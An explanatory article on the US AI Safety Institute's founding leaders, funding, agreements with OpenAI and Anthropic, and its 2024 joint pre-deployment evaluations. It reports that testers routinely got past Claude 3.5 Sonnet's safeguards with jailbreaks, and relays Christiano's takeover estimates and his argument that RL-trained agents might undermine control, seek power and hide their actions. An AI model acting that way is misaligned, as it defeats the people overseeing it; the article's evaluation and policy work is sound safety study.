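# The founding leadership of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, 2023–2025

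## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and how was its leadership chosen?

The US AI Safety Institute was a small government body that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their risks. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023. In February and April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named seven people to lead it: Elizabeth Kelly, Elham Tabassi, Paul Christiano, Adam Russell, Mara Quintero Campbell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero. The team broke up in 2025, and that June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

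The institute focused mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2024 these were the newest large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might, for example, ask a model to find and exploit flaws in software or to help with the steps of making a biological weapon, then score the results. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the public gets the model, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. Evaluation is distinct from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but doesn't remove it.

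### Why the job went to a standards agency

According to NIST (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American industry had poorer measurements to rely on than its rivals in Britain and Germany. Its scientists have since worked on everything from atomic clocks to computer chips, and it does not regulate anyone. Bloomberg Government's profile of the agency, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), put its staff at 3,400 and described AI testing as quite different from the physical science it was known for. But NIST already had experience with related technology. It published work on information retrieval in 1993, has researched speech recognition since the 1990s, and has studied bias in facial recognition for many years. Tabassi led the development of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, which it published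 in January 2023.

The better argument for NIST was that AI testing in 2023 had a measurement problem. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, complained that every company made up its own tests, called them red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and put them on its website. Nobody could repeat such tests or compare results between companies, and standards agencies exist to fix problems of that kind. Kelly gave a similar reason in July 2024 at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She also defended the unusual choice to put research, testing and guidance in one office (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She argued that the field was moving so fast that each had to inform the others, and that NIST already had the scientists to do it.

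Kelly argued against leaving the testing to the companies because the government knows things they do not. Defence and intelligence agencies understand cyberattacks, the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Health have people who work on biological threats, and the institute could bring that knowledge to the tests. Reich thought the companies had their own reasons to want an outside tester. They could say that they were not evaluating their own work, and they might face less liability if something went wrong.

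The agency cannot fine anyone or block a product, which makes it an easy partner for companies like these. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told Bloomberg Government that the agency's relationship with industry was "pretty seamless" after decades of joint work. But a company could stop cooperating if it no longer saw an advantage in it.

### The executive order and the announcement in London

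The institute grew out of promises that AI companies made to the White House in the summer of 2023. By Reich's account, the companies agreed to let the government test their newest models before release, chiefly to see whether they could help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, but also whether they could replicate without human help. Reich had no part in those talks, but his account explains the timing well, since someone in government now had to design and run the tests.

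On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.1 he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce guidelines for developing safe AI, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), and procedures for red-teaming, among other documents. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

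Section 4.2 had more force, because in it Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their own red-teaming. Until the department settled on a better threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

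The order's term for these systems was "dual-use foundation model". It covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Biden's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. In practice, the term covers much the same systems as "frontier model", but it defines them by the harm they could do rather than by how they compare with other models.

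None of this gave the institute any power of its own. Companies had to send their reports to the Department of Commerce, and section 4.1 does not mention a safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute a few days later in a speech at the US embassy in London. She was visiting for the first global AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. TIME reported that Britain announced its own institute a day after Harris spoke. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told the summit that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety.

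The official announcement, the Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), put the evaluation of the most advanced models at the centre of the institute's work. The department also promised standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, test environments for researchers, and cooperation with the British institute and others like it. A speech given at a workshop on 17 November (NIST, 2023) described the general approach as voluntary commitments combined with standards and the ability to evaluate.

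### No statute and little money

The department created the institute by administrative decision, without a law from Congress. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted such a law, warned in late 2024 that the department could narrow or abolish the institute the same way. But the institute did not depend on the executive order for its existence, so President Trump's revocation of the order did not undo it, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*.

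National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) was harsher, arguing that the institute had no authorisation from Congress to receive money or even to exist, and that the AI industry was lobbying to have its favourite agency written into law. The article is right about the authorisation but wrong to call the institute regulatory, because it could not order a company to do anything, and Reich recalled that its staff took pains to say they did not certify models as safe either. "Unlawful" also looks too strong, given that measurement and standards were already NIST's business and that Congress knew about the institute when it passed NIST's budget.

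That budget contains the first official figure for the institute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* that the fiscal year 2024 spending bill included "up to $10 million" to establish it, which he called a down payment. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, told NIST's advisers that the $10 million would come out of the agency's existing research funds, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. So the figure was a ceiling on what NIST could move from its other laboratories, a little over 1 per cent of its research budget. Reich's claim that Congress never funded the institute and that it lived on "couch change" from the department is a bit loose, but closer to the truth than Schumer's announcement.

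According to Szakal, the administration requested an increase of $47.7 million for 2025 for AI research, standards and testing, including the institute. Axios (2024) reported in April that NIST was short of cash and wanted $65 million for key parts of the executive order.

Efforts to establish the institute in law continued alongside the budget requests. Groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for such a law, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Bloomberg Government that the agency might be an efficient way to provide technical services to the whole government. According to Brookings, Representative Jay Obernolte, another Republican, tried with colleagues in 2024 to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill. Congress had still not authorised the institute when Reich gave his talk in March 2025.

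### The two rounds of appointments

Raimondo announced the first two leaders on 7 February 2024. Kelly, the director, came from the White House, where she had helped write the executive order. Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was already a senior scientist at NIST. Raimondo named the other five on 16 April. Neither announcement describes a search or a list of candidates, so how she chose these seven is mostly unknown. At least some of the choices were made before they were announced. NIST created its staff page for Campbell on 22 March, more than three weeks before Raimondo named her, and the press reported in March that some NIST staff objected to Christiano's expected appointment.

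Money probably also influenced who was chosen. Reich joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford University lent him under a law that lets outside organizations pay for people who work as full federal employees. Four of the seven (Kelly, Tabassi, Campbell and Latonero) came from executive branch posts, and only Christiano, Russell and Reich came from outside.

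The duties below for Kelly and Tabassi come from the Department of Commerce's announcement *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, and those for the rest come from its *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Leader | Title | Assigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Manage and oversee the institute; coordinate with other AI work across the government |
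| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Lead the main technical programmes, including research, guidance and model evaluations |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security; contribute guidance on such tests and on reducing risks |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders |
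| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Coordinate staff and decisions; design and oversee operations |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Advise the institute; lead its contact with civil society organisations |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Work with foreign institutes and international bodies on common guidance, testing and standards |

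On paper, the roles were clearly divided except on the technical side, where evaluating models was part of Tabassi's job and the core of Christiano's. Tabassi seems to have been responsible for the whole technical programme, including its links to the rest of NIST, and Christiano for the frontier tests. But Tabassi also kept a second post as NIST's chief AI adviser, and Reich later called Christiano the institute's chief technology officer. Reich may have misremembered the title, or may have been accurately describing who ran the testing day to day.

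Seven executives was a lot for such a small office. Reich believed he was about the fifth person the institute hired. If so, its leaders made up nearly all of its staff in April 2024, not counting the NIST scientists who worked with it. By June the institute had offices in Washington and San Francisco. Kelly's slides from a meeting with NIST's advisers that month put testing for threats to national security first and also included guidance and research. NIST published the slides together with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024).

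The leaders could seek outside help from a consortium of companies, universities, unions and nonprofits, whose members advised on evaluations and guidance. The consortium had more than 200 members when the Department of Commerce announced it in February 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. By that summer it had about 280.

### Mara Quintero Campbell

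Campbell had the least public job of the seven. She is a lawyer who studied political science at Bard College and then earned a degree from American University. Early in her government career she was associate general counsel, and later acting general counsel, of the Inter-American Foundation, a federal agency that funds community development in Latin America and the Caribbean. She then moved to the Economic Development Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that makes grants to struggling regions. As its deputy chief operating officer, she managed internal operations for 300 staff at headquarters and in six regional offices, according to NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024). She also ran major projects, including the agency's COVID response and its programmes under the American Rescue Plan Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds research and computer chip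 manufacturing.

Unlike those programmes, the institute had no law or large budget behind it. She had to build an office inside a federal agency with its own rules on hiring and spending, and some of her colleagues had never worked in government. Her title stayed "acting" on NIST's page. The page covers her duties and career but not her opinions on AI, and no public statement by her on AI risk has turned up elsewhere.

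## What had the leaders done before, and how did they see AI risk?

Campbell was one of five leaders with a background in law, philosophy or the social sciences. Only Tabassi and Christiano had trained in engineering or computer science, so the team relied largely on them for technical judgement. The two had learned to think about risk through very different work. Tabassi had spent 25 years measuring technology at NIST, while Christiano had spent much of his career on keeping powerful AI systems under human control.

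### Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly has spent most of her career in public service. After degrees from Duke, Oxford and Yale Law School, she became a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy. According to the Department of Commerce, she worked there on financial regulation and technology, and handled the domestic side of the AI executive order, including competition, privacy and support for workers and consumers. Before that, she helped start a company and stayed until it was sold. She told CSIS in July 2024 that the institute needed both kinds of experience, because she was trying to run something like a startup inside a government.

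Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, asked what she would say to people who think safety means slowing down. He had in mind an open letter that called for a pause in AI research. Kelly replied that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption and adoption drives innovation, so she saw no conflict.

The argument works best for harms that fall on the customer. A bank won't buy a model it can't trust with its accounts, and better tests might persuade it. But if a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, the victims are not the people who bought it. Kelly's partial answer was that a serious accident could become one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. That gives the industry a reason to avoid disasters, though any one company may still be tempted to let the others pay for prevention.

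At CSIS, she mostly described dangers from how people might misuse AI. The institute had just released draft guidance on deliberate misuse, and her examples were fake depictions of events, more potent cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. A model that speeds up programming or drug discovery can also speed up an attack. She did not want to judge the danger by a model's size, because smaller and more efficient models kept improving on scientific tests. The institute would therefore look for large jumps in ability as well as models above the executive order's computing threshold.

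By December she openly doubted how much anyone could recommend. At the Reuters NEXT conference in New York, she said of safeguards that "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't" (Insurance Journal, 2024). She said that jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, could be easy, and that people could tamper too easily with the digital watermarks that identify images as AI-generated. Her doubts fit poorly with the draft guidance from July, which recommended 21 practices. She wasn't contradicting herself, because she had said from the start that the institute would keep revising its guidance, but developers had good reason to treat those practices as informed guesses.

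### Elham Tabassi

Tabassi studied electrical engineering at Sharif University of Technology and Santa Clara University, and joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist. Brookings' *Elham Tabassi* credits her with inventing a method, now a global standard, for judging the quality of fingerprint images. She later became chief of staff and then associate director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. She was also the first federal coordinator for AI standards and the lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework.

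NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. In it, risk is a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The work has four parts:

- Govern: decide who is responsible and what the rules are.
- Map: establish what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test for the risks and keep track of them.
- Manage: choose which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

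The mapping matters because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A face recognition program that makes one mistake in a thousand may be fine for unlocking a phone but unacceptable for justifying an arrest, so no single score could show whether it is acceptable for both uses.

When Raimondo appointed her, Tabassi said that NIST was creating a science of AI safety, and that it had to begin with a firm understanding of what the technology could and could not do. She has continued to pursue this theme at the Brookings Institution, the think tank she joined after leaving NIST. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) reported in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* on an October 2025 workshop about testing AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. They started from the premise that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure" and thought that current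 measurements fell well short. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so one accuracy score is not enough. Test questions can leak into the training data, and developers can tune a system to a well-known test without improving it in real use.

They proposed adding trials in realistic settings, with real users and experts in the relevant field, and monitoring the system after release. More than 40 people took part in the workshop, so some views in the write-up may not be hers, but the emphasis on context matches the framework. By this standard, a pre-deployment evaluation is only a start, because it can show that a model can do something dangerous but not how the model will behave once it is connected to a hospital's records.

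Her interests at Brookings also extend beyond measurement. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical*, she said people should use AI in ways that make them more human, rather than to get a perfect answer in record time.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and took a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. He then ran the team at OpenAI that worked on the alignment of language models. His best-known contribution there was to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements when nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. For a language model it works like this:

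1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People read the answers and mark the one they prefer.
3. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
4. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty if it drifts too far from how it wrote before.

In the usual version of the third step, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A's score is two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices.

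The method helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. Its weakness is that it trains the model to produce answers that people approve of, which is not quite the same as doing what they want. A wrong answer can score well if it is convincing.

After OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on how to align future AI systems with human interests. He also launched a project there to test frontier models from outside the companies that built them, which now belongs to a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). That project was the part of his career closest to the institute's work, since the institute hired him to test such models for the government.

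### The reported objections from NIST staff

In March 2024, a month before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not name the staff or give their number. One source alleged that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone, and the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

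The staff objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, a related view that gives priority to the long-term future. They feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement think its concern with human extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The subject was already sensitive at NIST because, in December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had criticised the agency for secrecy about research grants connected with the institute. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

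Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, defended the choice. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that the executive order required. He also argued that NIST had to hire quickly to meet the order's deadlines. But he sympathised with the scientists, because NIST was used to careful measurement and would now be testing for hypothetical risks. If the appointment drove away NIST's best people, he hoped Raimondo would reconsider.

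The Department of Commerce did not mention the dispute when it announced Christiano in April. It cited his research center, his work on outside evaluations and his role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Raimondo called all the new leaders the best in their fields. The announcement made a good case for his competence but did not address his impartiality. Christiano's beliefs could hardly change the result of a test of whether a model helps users make a pathogen, if other people could repeat the test. They could influence which dangers he looked for, although the executive order had already set many of the priorities.

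### Christiano's estimates of the risk

SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) introduced Christiano as a "doomer" because he had told a podcast in 2023 that there was a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In the same interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at 10–20 per cent.

Christiano wrote a post that year to clear up the confusion, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces its figures. In September 2026, two years after the appointment, he gave new estimates in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Patel asked him for another estimate that November in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

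| Date | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22% | AI systems take over | No fixed end |
| 2023 | 20% | Most humans die, through a takeover or otherwise | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future, through a takeover or otherwise | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | The next year |
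| September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | The next three years |
| November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | The next year |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labour obsolete. His 22 per cent for a takeover combines 15 per cent for the AI that people build and 7 per cent for the even smarter systems that this AI might build later. The 46 per cent consists of that 22 per cent, another 9 per cent for extinction from other causes, and 15 per cent for other ways of ruining the future. Takeover therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the total. He told readers to treat these numbers as rough guesses that changed from day to day.

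The estimates from 2026 are about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, and they apply to particular years. Christiano's first reason for alarm was that AI might soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might fully automate this work within 18 months, and he thought anything from several months to several years was possible. Better AI would then provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve AI further. He argued that if this loop is strong enough, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

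His second reason concerns how companies train AI agents. They use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to get as much reward as it can. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano worked on early in his career, the reward comes from people's approval. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might undermine human control, seek power and hide what it had done if doing so went along with more reward. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility.

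In November he also pointed to the companies' poor security, saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a company slowed down for safety, he argued, a rival could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He therefore wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which might take six to 12 months. He admitted that few people agreed with him. He had joined OpenAI's board by then, but was speaking as a private citizen. The evidence that had changed his mind included hundreds of mathematical results that the two companies' AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026).

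In November, Christiano described his estimate for the next year as closer to 10 per cent than to 1, which doesn't mean it had risen to 10 per cent from the 4 per cent he gave in September. If he was comparing ratios, the midpoint between 1 and 10 per cent is about 3 per cent, so his September figure was already closer to 10. He had probably become more worried, given the new evidence he cited, but the two statements don't show by how much.

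His 2023 estimate of 22 per cent had no deadline, while his 2026 estimate of 4 per cent covers a single year in which powerful AI may not even arrive, so the lower figure does not mean his estimate fell. His three-year estimate also implies that the risk grows, averaging about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years if nothing goes wrong in the first.

### Adam Russell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero

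Russell came to AI from social anthropology, in which he has a doctorate from Oxford. He spent more than a decade as a programme manager at DARPA and IARPA, which fund ambitious research for the military and the intelligence agencies. Kelly's argument for safety depended on trust, and at IARPA Russell had launched research on how to measure trust and trustworthiness. At DARPA he launched programmes on the social sciences and AI. He then studied forecasting, teamwork between people and AI, and collective intelligence (how groups reach better judgements than their members) at the University of Maryland. While there, he also helped to set up a new federal agency for health research. When Raimondo chose him, he was running the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute.

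Reich is a professor of political science at Stanford with a doctorate in the philosophy of education. He had directed the university's ethics centre, helped lead its institute for human-centred AI and its centre on philanthropy and civil society, and written several books on technology, ethics and policy. His complaint about companies that invent their own tests was partly scientific and partly about who should judge whether a product is safe. His job included bringing in civil society groups, which gave people outside the companies and the government a way to take part.

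Latonero had been a senior consultant to the UN human rights office and the UN secretary-general's office. He was also a policy adviser at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society. He had worked on the AI Risk Management Framework as an adviser at NIST, so he knew Tabassi's approach first-hand. He then became deputy director of the White House office that coordinated AI policy across the government, where he helped with the executive order and international policy. This experience suited him to lead the institute's work with other governments.

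### The strategic vision of May 2024

The institute published its strategic vision on 21 May 2024, five weeks after Raimondo had completed the team. "Safety fosters innovation", Raimondo said in the Commerce Department announcement, which was also Kelly's argument. Kelly told CSIS that Raimondo had often made the point herself, so Kelly may have been following her boss rather than persuading her. By June it was the institute's stated belief. Kelly's slides, published by NIST (2024), gave the full argument that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

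Tabassi's outlook is just as easy to recognise in the mission, which, according to the slides, was to advance the science of AI safety and get people to use that science. Raimondo also wanted a global scientific network so that societies that respect human rights would write the rules for AI, an aim that suited Latonero's background.

The institute drew more on Christiano's method than on his forecast of AI risk. Its plan began with a new government capability to test frontier models directly, work he had started outside government. But when Kelly presented the first guidance on misuse that summer, she talked about attacks and weapons that people might create with AI's help. In making the public case for the institute, she put much less emphasis on Christiano's greatest worry, that AI systems might escape human control.

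## What did the team do with OpenAI, Anthropic and other governments?

By the summer of 2024 the institute had a team and a plan to test frontier models, but no right to access them before their public release. It asked for that access and got it through separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. These are written agreements to cooperate that do not bind the parties as a contract would.

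NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* sets out the terms of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Kelly called "just the start". Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. They would also work with the institute on research into how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

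NIST did not announce any duty for the companies to delay a release during testing or to act on the findings. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, contrasted the memoranda with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that lawmakers passed the same week. Companies would have faced penalties for breaking the bill's rules but not for withdrawing from a memorandum. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

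NIST summarised the memoranda in its announcement instead of releasing the text, so outsiders could not tell how many days of access the institute would get, whether it could test a model with the safeguards switched off, or what it could publish.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, pointed out that the British institute had tested an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in June. The Americans were joining work that Britain had begun, and the two governments had agreed in April to develop tests together.

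### How the two institutes tested a model

The institutes published two joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024, under the abbreviations US AISI and UK AISI. Each ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the procedure:

1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks, and read the results for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back.
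2. They corrected the instructions and the software.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings. The company received the initial findings before it released the model.

For hacking and programming tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had tried so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

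Many scores from these tasks are Pass@10 scores, the share of tasks that the model completed at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each one has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Pass@10 is a sensible way to measure hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

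### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their test results on 19 November. They had tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For comparison, they ran the earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In biology, the American testers used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection on practical laboratory research. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, gene cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. On sequences, it did much worse than the experts on its own, but slightly better once the testers gave it a programming tool with biology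 software. Testing the model alone would therefore have missed an ability that ordinary users could easily give it. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. British experts graded their 47 tasks by the skill required, starting at "technical non-expert". At the second level, "cybersecurity apprentice", the upgraded Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the tasks and the best comparison model solved 29 per cent, a difference of one task out of 14. When a model failed, the British testers sometimes gave it hints to see how much human help it needed, since a real attacker could work alongside it.

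The clearest result was that testers could get round the model's safeguards. When the American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, the model in most cases gave answers that it should have refused. The British team, which also had private jailbreaks, routinely got round the safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that a developer may have protections besides those in the model.

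The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* treated the findings on both biology and safeguards as alarming. That seems fair for the safeguards but too strong for the biology. The testers had not asked about biological weapons, and they warned that good answers to multiple-choice questions might not lead to success in a laboratory. They suggested studying how people do on real laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.

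### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their evaluation of it 13 days later. This time they tested only its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, not its safeguards. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The American institute had more help from other agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. On those, o1 did about as well as the best comparison models.

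The main scores from the two evaluations were as follows. The "best other" column gives the best score among the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
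| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 solved 18 of the 40 American hacking challenges, while the next best model solved 14. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. But no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

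US AISI and UK AISI reported in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* that the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that this version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. The institutes adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, and thought that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests. The low scores for software engineering may therefore reflect an unfinished product as much as a lack of ability.

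Both technical reports include results for the upgraded Sonnet, and the differences between them are another reason for caution. In November it scored 32.5 per cent on the American hacking challenges and 36 per cent at the British apprentice level. In December it scored 35 and 46 per cent, and the number of apprentice tasks had fallen from 14 to 13. With so few tasks, one extra success can move a score by seven points or more, and small changes in the testers' software can matter as much as the choice of model. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and that the scores were not a reliable way to rank the models.

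These results are for 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but the institutes' caveats remain more relevant. Staff had limited time and money, tried few ways of setting up the agent, and spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so they may have underestimated what the models could do. The institutes also wrote that nobody should treat the findings as a sign that a model was safe or fit to release.

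### Did voluntary testing leave the companies in charge?

The main objection to the agreements is that, if access is voluntary, a company chooses whether to hand over a model, which version the testers get and when they get it. It can also release the model regardless of what the testers find. An outside test may then reassure the public more than it should.

The Claude evaluation fits this objection. The institutes broke through the model's safeguards and reported their findings to Anthropic, which then released the model. Anthropic may have improved its protections before the release, but the institutes' summary did not mention any change. The public could not read the findings until four weeks after the release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document published with o1 on the day of its release, mentioned that two governments had tested the model but left out their results.

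One argument for the agreements is that no federal law required companies to submit models to government testers before release. The executive order only required companies to report the results of their own tests. Without the agreements, the institute would have had to wait for the public release, and its staff would have had less chance to learn how to test models.

The reports also support this argument, because they show that testing an unfinished model takes its own skill. After the first full run on o1, some of the model's errors remained, so the staff went back to the practice tasks, made more corrections and repeated the whole test. A less careful team might have mistaken a formatting error for a lack of hacking ability. The staff also learned that a biology test without tools can be misleading. They brought in specialists from the security agencies who understood real attacks.

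On this evidence the agreements were worth having. They helped the government learn about the models, although the critics are right that the companies kept every important decision. If the government had refused access until Congress passed a law, it would have known less about the models and had no trained testers when the law took effect. The weaker part of the arrangement was its secrecy. The government could have published the terms of access and the companies' responses to its findings while leaving the companies free to release their models.

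### The International Network

The institute's work with Britain was also a model for the global network that Raimondo wanted. The network gained some diplomatic support on 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union declared at an AI summit in Seoul that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, a day after the Claude results came out. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul declaration. Two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, did not join the network as separate members.

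The United States was the first chair, so Kelly's small office had a leading part in setting the agenda. Latonero was the office's link to the foreign institutes. At the meeting, governments and private foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and its risks. That was slightly more than NIST's spending limit for establishing the institute in 2024, although the money was not for testing frontier models.

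The network also presented its first joint test. American, British and Singaporean teams had tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, in October and November. They needed no special agreement because Meta had published the model's parameters for download. The teams ran three public tests, covering school-level mathematics problems, questions about short passages of text, and general knowledge in 14 languages.

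The first two tests were too easy to reveal much about leading models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged this but said the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, not to discover anything new about Llama. Experts from the three countries met weekly to coordinate the work and analyse the results. This modest start was useful because even the American and British institutes had seen their scores for the same model shift within a month. Governments need to agree on the details of how to run a test before they can rely on each other's results.

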